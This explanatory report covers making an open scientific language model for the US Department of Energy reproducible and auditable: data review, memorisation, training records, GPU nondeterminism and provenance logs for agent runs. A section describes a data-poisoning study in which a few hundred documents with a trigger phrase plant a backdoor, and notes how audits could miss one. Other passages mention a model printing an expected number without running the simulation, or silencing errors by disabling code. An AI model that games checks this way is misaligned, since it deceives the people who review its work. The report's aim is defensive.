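Reviewers who assess files one at a time can miss what the files reveal together. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs most classified information, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a sensitive connection that the separate items do not. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore asked a few young physicists without weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years.

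A language model might make some of these connections itself. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, with each distance in a separate document. The models could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no document named it. The models, especially the smaller ones, were unreliable on more complex problems, and a weapon design is far more complex than a city's position. The experiment still gives reviewers a reason to check what a model could infer from a whole collection, in addition to reading each document.

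The obvious remedy is to review related material together. DOE could ask a team of cleared experts to try to reconstruct sensitive information from the whole proposed collection, with a model's help. The team would need to see what all 17 laboratories had contributed, since one might release a material's properties and another the conditions of its use. The team couldn't check every combination of this material with what is already on the public web, so it would have to concentrate on topics where a mistake would do the most harm.

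### Text a model learns by heart

After extracting contact details from GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues measured how much text language models memorise. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), they gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether the models continued it exactly. Larger models reproduced more, as did models given longer prompts, and passages that appeared many times in the training data were much more likely to be reproduced. The researchers estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data.

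These results matter for run logs because a supercomputer may print the same username, directory and machine name at the start of 10,000 jobs, and each repetition makes the model more likely to memorize them. Removing duplicates helps a good deal, but a search for exact matches can miss a near-copy with a new date.

Developers can test for memorisation by planting harmless synthetic secrets, called canaries. Arcee might add a sentence with an invented nine-digit code to the training data, then ask how probable the trained model finds that code compared with all the others it could have been. Carlini and colleagues defined a measure for this, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019):

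exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

There are a billion possible nine-digit codes. The exposure is about 30 bits if the model ranks the planted code first, and 1 bit, about what chance would produce, if the code ranks halfway down the list. Arcee could plant some codes once and others 100 times to learn how much repetition it takes for the model to memorise them.

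A low canary score doesn't prove that real secrets are safe, because a real password may appear in a context that makes it easier to memorize than the canary. A test on a small pilot model will also tend to understate the problem in a model with a trillion weights, so neither result is enough to clear the data for release.

 A safer working rule is for laboratories to clear for training only what they could tolerate seeing verbatim in an answer.

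### Planted documents

An attacker might also add material to the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a particular phrase. Researchers call this data poisoning, and the hidden behaviour a backdoor. Many had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger training runs harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce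 gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and random tokens. They ran each setup three times and also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes, which made 72 models in all.

Poisoning with 100 documents did not work reliably, but 250 documents worked at every model size tested. For the largest model, they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data.

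The study's pattern may not hold for a trillion-weight model, which would be about 77 times as large as the largest one tested. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. An attacker who wanted a research agent to write a slightly wrong physical constant whenever it saw a certain library name might need many more documents, or post-training might remove the behaviour. But such an error would be much harder to notice than gibberish.

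Reading a sample is a weak defence against so few documents. If 250 poisoned files were hidden among a million, reviewers who read 3,000 at random would miss all of them a little under half the time, even if they could recognise a poisoned file on sight. Knowing who supplied each file helps more, as does recording a checksum at clearance so that Arcee can detect later changes. The programme also names and credits its contributors, which should deter some attackers. These measures help little if a contributor unknowingly passes on a poisoned public library, or if the planted text is in the web pages that Arcee gathers itself.

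### What contributors can still control

Contributors keep ownership of their data and set terms for its use, but they have much less practical control once Arcee has trained on it and released the weights. For example, a university might allow only non-commercial research. Arcee could respect that condition when handling the files, but if it released the weights under Apache 2.0, any company could profit from a model trained on them. To prevent that, Arcee would have to decline the data, choose a narrower licence for the whole model or persuade the university to accept wider terms.

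The template contracts for the separate funding call illustrate two approaches. Under the data use agreement, each party may use the other's existing data and models only for the project, under a licence that the owner can revoke, and any later use needs a separate licence. This could work for a model that stays within the project, but revoking the licence would not affect weights already released to the public. The Department of Energy (DOE) also offers a simpler agreement that suits an open model better. The parties exchange no proprietary information, guarantee that they have the right to publicly distribute everything they exchange, and agree to publish the resulting data, code and weights under an open-source licence. DOE and Arcee have not announced which approach Genesis-Science-1 follows.

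Contributors should settle the terms for withdrawing data before they deliver any. Until release, Arcee could honour a withdrawal request by returning to a checkpoint from before the data entered training, but it would have to repeat all the training after that point. A fair agreement would set a deadline for withdrawal and state that data cannot be withdrawn after release.

### One simulation campaign, sorted

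Imagine that a laboratory and a turbine manufacturer have simulated hydrogen flames in a new burner under a CRADA. They ran 400 simulations, some of a standard test flame and the rest of the manufacturer's design. The laboratory now wants to contribute the campaign to a public model. It might sort the files like this:

| Material | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's flow solver, already open source | Publish | Anyone can download it; reviewers only need to confirm that the version matches |
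| Inputs for the standard test flame | Publish | They come from a published experiment and contain no company data |
| Logs of the test-flame runs, including crashes | Publish after cleaning | The failures are useful, but usernames, email addresses and machine names are not |
| Results behind the figures in a journal paper | Publish | They are already due for release with the paper |
| A solver manual that quotes a textbook at length | Train on but do not publish | The textbook's publisher has licensed training but not redistribution, and accepts that short passages may reappear |
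| A university partner's debugging notes | Train on but do not publish | The university has agreed to training but wants to publish its own edited version |
| Burner geometry, with the inputs, logs and results that reveal it | Exclude | CRADA protection still applies |
| Source code of a commercial chemistry library | Exclude | The laboratory's licence does not let it share the code |
| Pressures and fuel mixtures from the last 50 burner runs | Exclude | Each pair of numbers is harmless, but together they cluster around the manufacturer's unannounced design |
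| Two failed test-flame runs with an expert's diagnosis | Exclude from training | Evaluators can use them later as an unseen test |

The middle category is small because it suits only material whose owner can accept some leakage. Copyright or a wish to publish first can justify putting a file there, but secrecy cannot, because a user might get the model to repeat the file.

The laboratory should record the reason for every exclusion, because some reasons expire. When the CRADA protection ends, the laboratory can ask the manufacturer about the burner runs again. If the manufacturer agrees and the files pass a new review, the laboratory can offer them for a later model.

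## Training so that others can check or repeat it

After the laboratories deliver their cleared files, Arcee will mix them with much more text from other sources and train on the result. Outsiders can check this process only if Arcee keeps a training record, which consists of the data list, code, settings, logs and checkpoints. Arcee has to save most of this during the run because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

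### What belongs in the record

The record begins with a list of every file in the training data, with each file's source, date, licence and checksum. Others need the list to check whether a test question was in the training data, and a laboratory needs the checksums to confirm that Arcee trained on the version the laboratory cleared.

Developers discard much of the text they collect, so the record should also include the filtering code and anything that code relies on. The Apertus team trained classifiers to score web pages for toxicity in nine languages and dropped the highest-scoring 5 per cent in each, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues describe in *Apertus* (2025). Repeating that step requires the classifiers, which the team published. If a developer withholds its filtering code, outsiders have to trust its claim that it removed private or hazardous text.

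The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, affects every later step. Singh and colleagues built Trinity Large's 200,000-token vocabulary before they had settled its multilingual data, so languages other than English are less well represented in the vocabulary than in the training data. Someone who built a new tokeniser from the final data would get different tokens from the same text, and could not match a document to the training step that used it.

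That matching also requires the order of the data. Programs shuffle documents with pseudo-random numbers, which repeat exactly if they start from the same number, called a seed. But a single seed rarely fixes the whole order. The Apertus team changed its data seed three times as it moved between data mixtures. For Trinity Large, several loading programs tokenised and interleaved documents during the run. If a developer loses the order, nobody can replay part of the run or establish which data the model had been trained on by a given checkpoint. With its first open model, *OLMo* (2024), Ai2 released tools that reproduce the order and show which data was used at each step.

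Software and hardware versions can affect results even when everything else matches. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that, even with fixed random seeds, results sometimes differed between software versions, platforms and types of processor. Teams also change software during large training runs. Singh and colleagues searched through nightly builds of PyTorch, their training library, for one that worked well on their new processors, and later switched to another that was about 5 per cent faster. An outsider who gets a different result and doesn't know which versions were used can't tell whether the original claim was false or the library was different.

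The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers lower it over time on a schedule. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the schedule for its 32-billion-weight model was planned over 5.93 trillion tokens, but training stopped at 5.5 trillion, so the rate ended at 0.0000621 instead of 0.00006. The difference is small, but a reader who knew only the plan would train a slightly different model and might blame the data for the mismatch.

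The training record should include failures too. Singh and colleagues planned to use z-loss, a penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing too large, but a bug set its strength to zero. When they became concerned about the growing scores, they added the penalty partway through the run at a hundredth of the planned strength, so anyone who followed the original settings would train a different model. The Apertus team tried a faster 8-bit number format late in its run, saw the error jump after roughly 300 billion tokens, and rolled back. Without a log of such events, outsiders can't work out which data shaped the final weights, or whether the developer trained several models and published the best one.

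If the checkpoints are missing, an outsider who wants to check any part of the run has to start again from the beginning.

The post-training record should contain the tasks, the model's attempts at them and the reward code, which scores each attempt. Suppose a laboratory contributes a task in which the model must repair a simulation, and the reward code checks only the final number it prints. The model could learn to print the expected number without running the simulation, and outsiders who couldn't read the code would struggle to find out why. For Trinity Large, Arcee used a learned reward model wherever it had no objective check, so outsiders would also need the reward model's weights.

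### Why an exact rerun still fails

Even with a complete record, a second run will usually end with different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the total. Developers do much of their training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Therefore:

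(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Processors often keep running totals in a 32-bit floating-point format and round to bfloat16 only at the end. This makes the rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. In 32-bit floating point, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 still gives 16,777,216.

To multiply large matrices quickly, a graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum among many small units and then combines their results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that Nvidia's standard library chooses among many ways of splitting the work, according to the type of GPU and the shape of the matrices. Two types of GPU may therefore group the same numbers differently. Some programs also add each part to the total as soon as it is ready, and the order in which the parts finish varies from run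 to run. The number of GPUs matters as well, since each one calculates gradients (the directions in which the weights should move) for its own share of the text before the system adds them together.

*DASH* (2026) ran the same gradient calculation ten times and found that the largest differences averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the set-up. Fixing the order of addition reduced the differences to zero. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so these small differences can build up over a million steps. Trinity Large's design probably makes this worse. It routes each token to 4 of 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny change in the routing scores can switch a token to a different expert.

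Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts, adds another difficulty. One program usually generates the attempts while another calculates the updates. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that the two can assign quite different probabilities to the same tokens, partly because they may divide the model among different numbers of GPUs. This is a good reason to save the attempts, so that an outsider can check the scoring even if she can't reproduce them.

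Developers can force a fixed order of addition, but this slows the computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that rewriting the matrix multiplication in this way reduces its speed by about 20 per cent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives a slowdown of about 61.5 per cent for one early system, and about 34 per cent after other engineers improved it. These figures come from running finished models, so they are only a rough guide to training. If training lost 20 per cent of its speed, the main Apertus run would take 7.5 million GPU-hours instead of six million. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims to have made its training and its finished model repeatable to the last bit with minimal overhead. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that the slowdown is shrinking.

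Deterministic settings also make training repeatable only on the same type of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions on individual examples. It proposes that the developer calculate in higher precision than the model needs, round at agreed points and log the close rounding decisions so that an auditor can copy them. The researchers tested this on models of up to 117 million weights, less than 1/3,000 the size of Trinity Large.

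For most purposes, statistical agreement is a more practical goal than exact repetition. A team can train several small models that differ only in their seeds and measure how much the results vary. If five models finish with losses (the measure of prediction error) between 2.49 and 2.51, a developer's claim of 2.50 for the same set-up is credible, but a claim of 2.40 needs explaining. Exact repetition is still useful for finding bugs, and it makes it harder for a dishonest developer to hide a small change.

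### Three training runs compared

| | Olmo 3 (32B) | Apertus (70B) | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 32 billion | 70 billion | 400 billion, of which 13 billion are active for each token |
| Main pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Hardware | Up to 1,024 Nvidia H100s | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s | 2,048 Nvidia B300s |
| Processor-hours | About 1 million | About 6 million | About 1.6 million |
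| What an outsider can repeat | Every stage, to statistical agreement | Most stages, after rebuilding the data | Tests of the released weights |

Ai2 published the fullest record of the three. For Olmo 3, it released a pool of nine trillion tokens of cleaned text, the pretraining mix of about six trillion tokens, and the code it used to remove duplicates and look for test questions. With these, the checkpoints and the post-training data, an outsider can start from almost any stage of training, for instance by changing the data mix and retraining, or by repeating only the post-training on the base model.

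Some of the work still required judgement. After the main run, Ettinger and colleagues continued training in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged the resulting weights and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoints. In post-training they tried four learning rates for the first stage and later extended their best reinforcement learning run by 21 days. Someone who repeated every script but chose a different candidate would get a different model.

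The Apertus team wanted to respect the wishes of website owners who had opted out of AI training, even if they did so after their pages had been copied. Owners state such wishes in a file named robots.txt. In January 2025 the team tried to collect this file from the million largest English-language web domains and the million largest in other languages. It then removed all text, going back to 2013, from sites that barred AI crawlers, which reduced the English tokens by about 8 per cent and the rest by about 4 per cent. The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers.

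Outsiders can check these claims and see their limits because the code is public. The team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission, and it left personal information in the mathematics and code data because its filter wrongly flagged too much text there. An outsider who wants to rebuild the same dataset, however, needs the robots.txt files from January 2025, since website owners keep changing them.

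Alps is a general scientific supercomputer, and its engineers had to adapt it for a training run that lasted about three months. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes mismatched network libraries, a Linux bug that crashed machines, and a faulty compiler library that stopped large jobs from starting until the engineers replaced it. The team also changed how it divided the model among GPUs as more machines became available, and it doubled the batch (the amount of text processed between updates) after 4.4 trillion tokens. The account is very useful to other supercomputing centres, but few could spare 4,096 GPUs for three months to repeat the run.

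Singh and colleagues are candid about what went wrong with Trinity Large, but they give outsiders much less information for checking or repeating its training. They describe the kinds and amounts of data but don't list the sources. DatologyAI, which curated the data, also generated more than eight trillion tokens of synthetic text, largely by having models rewrite web pages and code. Anyone who generated this text again would probably get different wording, even with the original pages and prompts.

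In the first attempts to train Trinity Large, the routing sent a growing share of the tokens to a few experts until others stopped being useful. The team was short of time and made six changes at once. The next run was stable, but nobody has tested which changes were necessary. Arcee will face the same question with Genesis-Science-1, which it plans to build on the next generation of Trinity. Outsiders can run Trinity Large and copy its published architecture, but they can't repeat its pretraining without the data.

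### What a rerun would cost

Researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple rule, which Ai2 applies in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its report on an earlier model:

compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per active weight for each token. The model uses about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to change the weights takes roughly four more.

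For Trinity Large, the rule gives 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 400 billion weights instead of only the active ones would make the estimate 31 times too high. For Apertus, whose weights are all active, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, close to the team's more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. For Olmo 3, it gives 1.1 × 10²⁴.

Compute is only a rough guide to cost. Olmo 3's main run would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours at its full measured speed, but crashes and other delays raised this to about 980,000. Ettinger and colleagues assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the run at about $2 million. They estimate $2.75 million for the whole project, including post-training. Trinity Large took only about a quarter more compute than Olmo 3 but two-thirds more processor-hours, even on newer chips. Sparse models such as Trinity Large spend a lot of time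 moving tokens between processors, which the rule for estimating compute leaves out.

Assuming a B300 costs $5 an hour, repeating Trinity Large's pretraining would cost about $8 million. The $20 million that Dina reports is for Arcee's whole 2025 range, so it is a poor estimate of the price of a rerun. Arcee AI hasn't announced how many tokens Genesis-Science-1 will train on or how many of its weights will be active. If it has a trillion weights, with the same share active and the same token count as Trinity Large, its pretraining would take two and a half times as much compute, or about four million B300-hours at the same efficiency.

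Storing checkpoints is also expensive. Resuming training smoothly requires the weights and the optimiser state, which includes running averages of past gradients for every weight. Each weight and each average are commonly stored in four bytes. AdamW, the most widely used optimiser, keeps two averages, for a total of 12 bytes per weight. The Apertus team used an optimiser that keeps three, for a total of 16. A checkpoint of Apertus takes about 140 gigabytes for the weights alone at two bytes each, and about 1.1 terabytes with everything needed to resume. Arcee trained most of Trinity Large with Muon, which keeps only one average, so a full checkpoint would take about 3.2 terabytes, compared with 0.8 for the weights alone.

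The Apertus team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or more than 4,000 times. Keeping all of them in full would take about 5 petabytes. A developer could instead publish one in a hundred, which would take about 50 terabytes, less than the 63 terabytes that Coles and colleagues needed for the tokenised training data. Publishing the next checkpoint along with each of these would bring the total to about 100 terabytes, but it would be better still, because an outsider could then repeat the 250 training steps between the two.

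### Checking part of the run

The check that takes the least computing is to rebuild the tokenised data and compare hashes. Tokenising the whole Apertus dataset took about 60 hours of work for a single four-processor machine, which is negligible compared with the six million GPU-hours of training. Tokenising produces whole numbers, so the hashes should match exactly. Earlier filtering steps may not repeat exactly when they use classifiers, because rounding can push a borderline page over the threshold. A match confirms that the published text produces the published tokens, but the developer could still have trained on something else.

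An auditor can test that by replaying a segment between two checkpoints. Late in the Apertus run, 250 steps covered about 4.2 billion tokens. At the speed the team measured, a replay would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, or two days on 32 GPUs, the smallest number with enough memory. At $2 an hour it would cost about $3,200. The auditor loads the first checkpoint with its optimiser state, trains on the recorded data in the recorded order, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. One reasonable measure is:

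mismatch = distance(replayed end, published end) ÷ distance(published start, published end)

Here distance means the ordinary geometric distance between two sets of weights. A mismatch of zero means the replay matched the published checkpoint exactly, while a value near one means it missed by about as much as the weights moved during the segment. The auditor should run the replay twice to learn how much mismatch rounding alone produces.

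The developer must publish the hashes of all its checkpoints before the auditor chooses a segment. Otherwise it could prepare checkpoints to suit her choice. Even then, if a developer had altered 1 per cent of the segments, 20 random replays would miss all of the altered ones about four times in five. The auditor would need about 300 replays, at a cost of nearly $1 million, for a 95 per cent chance of catching one. Rounding noise might also hide a small change. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in smaller models would fit easily into one segment, and might barely affect the mismatch between the replay and the developer's checkpoint.

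Small-scale reruns test the training recipe instead of the finished model. Ai2 released a sample of 150 billion tokens from its Olmo 3 pretraining mix for such reruns. Training a 7-billion-weight model on the sample would take about 5,400 GPU-hours at Ai2's measured speed and cost roughly $11,000. A university group could afford such runs, for example to compare two data filters. However, small models often score no better than chance on mathematics and code, so Ettinger and colleagues had to judge them partly by how well the models predicted the correct answers.

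Some effects also appear only at full size. When the Apertus team lowered the learning rate near the end of training, its 8-billion-weight model improved noticeably faster, as the team expected from earlier research, but its 70-billion-weight model did not. The team suspects that the larger model's peak learning rate was too low. A small rerun can show that a recipe is plausible, but it can't confirm that a developer followed it in the large run.

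An auditor can also look for traces of the claimed data in the model. Models usually predict a passage slightly better just after training on it, and the effect fades as training continues. If the developer says it used a certain batch between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict that batch better than the earlier one did, and the improvement should be larger than on similar text the model wasn't trained on. This test takes far less computing than a replay and doesn't require the optimiser state.

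The Apertus team published passages that would be useful for such a test. It had taken them from Project Gutenberg books and planted them in the training data, repeating them between 1 and 128 times. The team added one set during the first nine trillion tokens and another during the next three trillion. Checkpoints from before the nine-trillion mark should therefore show no sign of training on the second set, unless the same books also appeared in the web data. The auditor would have to compare probabilities, because the team trained the model in a way that prevents it from reproducing text word for word.

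These traces are better evidence that a developer used the data it declared than that it used no other data. An auditor can't test for a document she doesn't know about, and a page that appeared once among trillions of training tokens may have no measurable effect on the model. Complete logs and random replays make undeclared data harder to hide, but the developer could still fine-tune the model on other data after the last checkpoint it discloses.

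None of these checks requires the developer to publish its data. DOE could ask Arcee to publish checkpoint hashes during training and let laboratory staff replay random segments under a confidentiality agreement. Argonne's Aurora supercomputer uses Intel GPUs, so a replay there could match a run on Nvidia hardware only statistically. It would be better for Arcee to give the auditors a few days on its own cluster before it changes the software or hands the machines to another project.

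## Running the model and recording its research

Anyone who wants to check the trained model's research needs a run record, which is a log of the prompts, tool calls, code changes, data and outputs from one piece of research. Software around the model has to keep this log. DOE and Arcee plan to build such software for Genesis-Science-1 and call it a governed execution system.

### The planned execution system

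The Department of Energy (DOE) says the model will use approved tools inside "sandboxed, staged environments". A sandbox is an isolated area of a computer where a bad command can't damage other people's files. DOE doesn't explain "staged", but software engineers normally use the word for trying a change on a test copy before making it on the real system.

The system will track each task, save its progress, and manage retries and recovery. A supercomputer job may wait two days in a queue and then run for twelve hours, so the system has to resume the task with the model's plan and earlier results intact. It also needs to limit retries, because an agent could otherwise keep resubmitting the same faulty job.

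People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model will not have blanket access to DOE's systems. DOE hasn't announced who will give these approvals or how large a job must be to need one. If scientists have to approve every five-minute test, they will probably stop reading the requests. But an agent could use up a project's computing time on many small jobs if only very large ones need approval, unless the project also caps the total.

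Arcee AI counts a run as successful only if the system carries the work from plan to report, changes its approach when the evidence changes, recovers when a tool fails, and leaves a record clear enough for someone else to examine. Experts will then decide whether they trust the result and whether others could reproduce it from the evidence supplied. By this standard, a correct answer with a poor record should fail, so Arcee has a reason to train the model to work in a way others can follow.

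DOE and Arcee do not list the execution system among their planned releases. Someone who downloads the weights can run them in any agent program, without approvals or a log. Journals and colleagues therefore can't assume that work done with Genesis-Science-1 comes with a usable record, and will have to ask for one.

### What each entry is for

DOE and Arcee name six kinds of item that the system will record for each run.

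| Recorded item | What a second researcher can check with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether the instructions steered the model towards a particular answer |
| Tool calls | Which commands the model ran, in what order, and which of them failed |
| Code changes | Whether a repair altered the science as well as removing the error |
| Datasets | Whether the model used the right version, and whether she has the same one |
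| Intermediate artefacts, such as partial results | Where two attempts at the same work begin to differ |
| Conclusions | Whether the final claim follows from the outputs |

The prompts are part of the method. Researchers at Oak Ridge used Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates variations of existing code, to speed up scientific software on the Frontier supercomputer. They got better results when they defined the goal carefully and emphasised correctness in scoring the variations. "How you ask AI to accomplish a goal matters a lot", the computer scientist Oscar Hernandez said in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*.

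The published list leaves out some things a second researcher would need: the exact weights the model ran with, the settings that controlled how it picked each token, the versions of the compilers and libraries, and what people approved. The system may well record all of these, but DOE and Arcee should add them to the list because they are easy to save during a run and sometimes impossible to recover later.

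### A failed simulation, diagnosed and rerun

Suppose a researcher simulates a hydrogen flame on a grid of cells 0.2 millimetres wide. She reduces the width to 0.1 millimetres to see more detail, and the new run crashes after six hours. She asks the AI model to find the cause and finish the run without changing the physics.

Many flow solvers become unstable if the fastest signal in the gas crosses too much of a cell in one time step. Engineers measure this with the Courant number:

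Courant number = signal speed × time step ÷ cell width

If signals travel at 1,000 metres per second and the time step is 0.1 microseconds, a signal covers 0.1 millimetres per step. The Courant number was therefore 0.5 on the old grid and is 1.0 on the new one. If the solver is stable only up to 0.8, the model can fix the run by halving the time step. That doubles the number of steps, so the run will need 1,280 node-hours (hours on one of the supercomputer's machines) instead of the 640 the researcher had planned.

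A reviewer would need roughly these entries:

1. The researcher's full prompt, with a checksum for the model's weights and the settings used.
2. Checksums for the original input file, the solver and the crash log.
3. The model's first attempt, in which it restarted the job unchanged and the job crashed at the same simulated moment. A random hardware fault would be unlikely to strike twice at that point.
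4. The commands that read the cell width and time step, the calculation of the Courant number, and the page of the solver's manual that gives the limit.
5. A line-by-line comparison of the old and new input files, in which only the time step differs.
6. The log of a short test that ran past the moment of the crash.
7. The name of the person who approved the 1,280 node-hours, and the information she had when she did so.
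8. The job number, machine and software versions for the full rerun, and checksums for its outputs.
9. The flame speed that the model reports, its uncertainty, and the script that calculated both from the outputs.

The file comparison is probably the most valuable entry. The model could also have stopped the crash by adding artificial smoothing, which blurs the flame and may change its speed. Either repair would give the researcher a finished run and a plausible flame speed. The record lets a reviewer rule out the smoothing, though she would still need other tests to check the flame speed.

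Agents already do work of this kind. The Department of Energy's *ModCon Confab26* (2026), a set of slides on the Genesis Mission's shared software, describes a demonstration in which an agent moved a program called MATEY from Frontier to Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne. By DOE's own account, the agent resolved six runtime errors, built the software environment and ran a training job in 55 minutes, with no manual intervention in the computing. An outsider checking this work would want to see all six errors and their fixes, since an agent can make an error disappear by switching off the part of the program that raised it.

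### Linking the entries together

A reviewer can keep track of nine entries by reading them, but with thousands she needs software to follow the connections between them, and different laboratories need to store those connections in the same way. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's technical standards, publishes a standard for this called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

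PROV has three core classes. An entity is a thing, such as a data file, and an activity is a process, such as a simulation, that uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so the word covers people and ordinary programs as well as AI agents. Standard relations connect the three. In the flame example, the rerun "used" the new input file, the file "was generated by" the model's edit, and the edit "was associated with" the model. These links form a graph that a computer can search in both directions. If someone later discovers a bug in the solver, a search can find every result that depended on that solver.

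Ordinary PROV has no dedicated way to record prompts or a language model's responses. Some agent programs log these, but usually keep them separate from the record of simulations and data files. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), from Oak Ridge and Argonne, combines the two records by adding classes for AI agents, each use of a tool and each call to a model. The resulting graph links each model call to its prompt, its response and details of the model such as its name, provider and settings. It also links a response to any tool action it influenced, and can include where each task ran and how much of the hardware it used.

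The team built this into Flowcept, an open-source program for recording scientific workflows. A developer adds one line of code above a tool's function, and Flowcept saves the inputs and outputs every time the agent uses the tool. A wrapper around the language model saves its prompts and responses.

Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow for a metal 3D printer. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible control settings, another program scores them, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so a single mistake could spread through thousands of layers. A researcher can use the graph to trace a strange choice back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, or forward to the layers it affected.

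The trial is encouraging but limited. It used an imitation of a workflow still under development, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulations was unfinished. The team demonstrated five kinds of search, but did not measure how often these searches help people find real errors or how much the recording slows the work. Their first version saved only the agent's name and identifier, although the format can also store the versions of its tools. DOE and Arcee haven't named a format for Genesis-Science-1, but PROV-AGENT is an obvious candidate because DOE laboratories developed it.

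### Replaying a run

The quickest way to check a run is to read the log. A reviewer of the flame simulation could recalculate the Courant number and compare the two input files in a few minutes, but she would be trusting that the commands produced the recorded outputs.

She can test that by re-executing the recorded code and tool calls, without using the model. If she runs the solver with the new input file and gets the same flame speed to within rounding error, she has good evidence that the calculation happened as recorded. The full rerun would take another 1,280 node-hours, so she might repeat only the short test and the final analysis. Some tool calls won't repeat exactly, so the record has to contain what they originally returned. A web search may return different pages next month, and nobody can repeat a measurement on a sample that the first experiment destroyed.

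A more demanding check is to give the model the same task again and see whether it makes the same decisions. Repeating the task can show whether the diagnosis was typical of the model or a lucky guess. This check requires the same weights, and even with them the model may decide differently.

### Why the model's answers vary at zero temperature

Part of the variation is deliberate. The model gives each possible next token a score, and a program turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours high scores:

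probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ temperature) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all tokens

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the program picks the higher-scoring one about 52 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 73 per cent of the time at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the program takes the token with the highest score instead. The same prompt should then always give the same answer.

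In practice, the output often varies between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that a common explanation for this is wrong for finished models. Many engineers blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive, which can disturb training. But running a model normally involves no additions of that kind, and a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets an identical result every time.

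The company instead traces the variation to batching. To use its processors efficiently, a server handles many users' requests together, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which very slightly changes the rounding and therefore the scores. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order. Each later token depends on the ones already chosen, so the rest of the answer may also change.

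To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion weights, using a temperature of zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

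Both phrases are correct, but an agent's choices can have larger consequences. If the model had a 1 per cent chance of issuing a different command at each step, only about 13 per cent of 200-step runs would follow the original path to the end.

The company rewrote the three operations in the model that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. In one of them, the attention step, the usual software might divide 1,000 items into four groups of 250 or into some other number of groups, depending on the load. The new software fixes the group size, for example at 256, so 1,000 items always form three full groups and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

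The fix makes the model slower. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention step. Other engineers have since reduced the slowdown further. Results can still change with a different type of GPU or a new software version.

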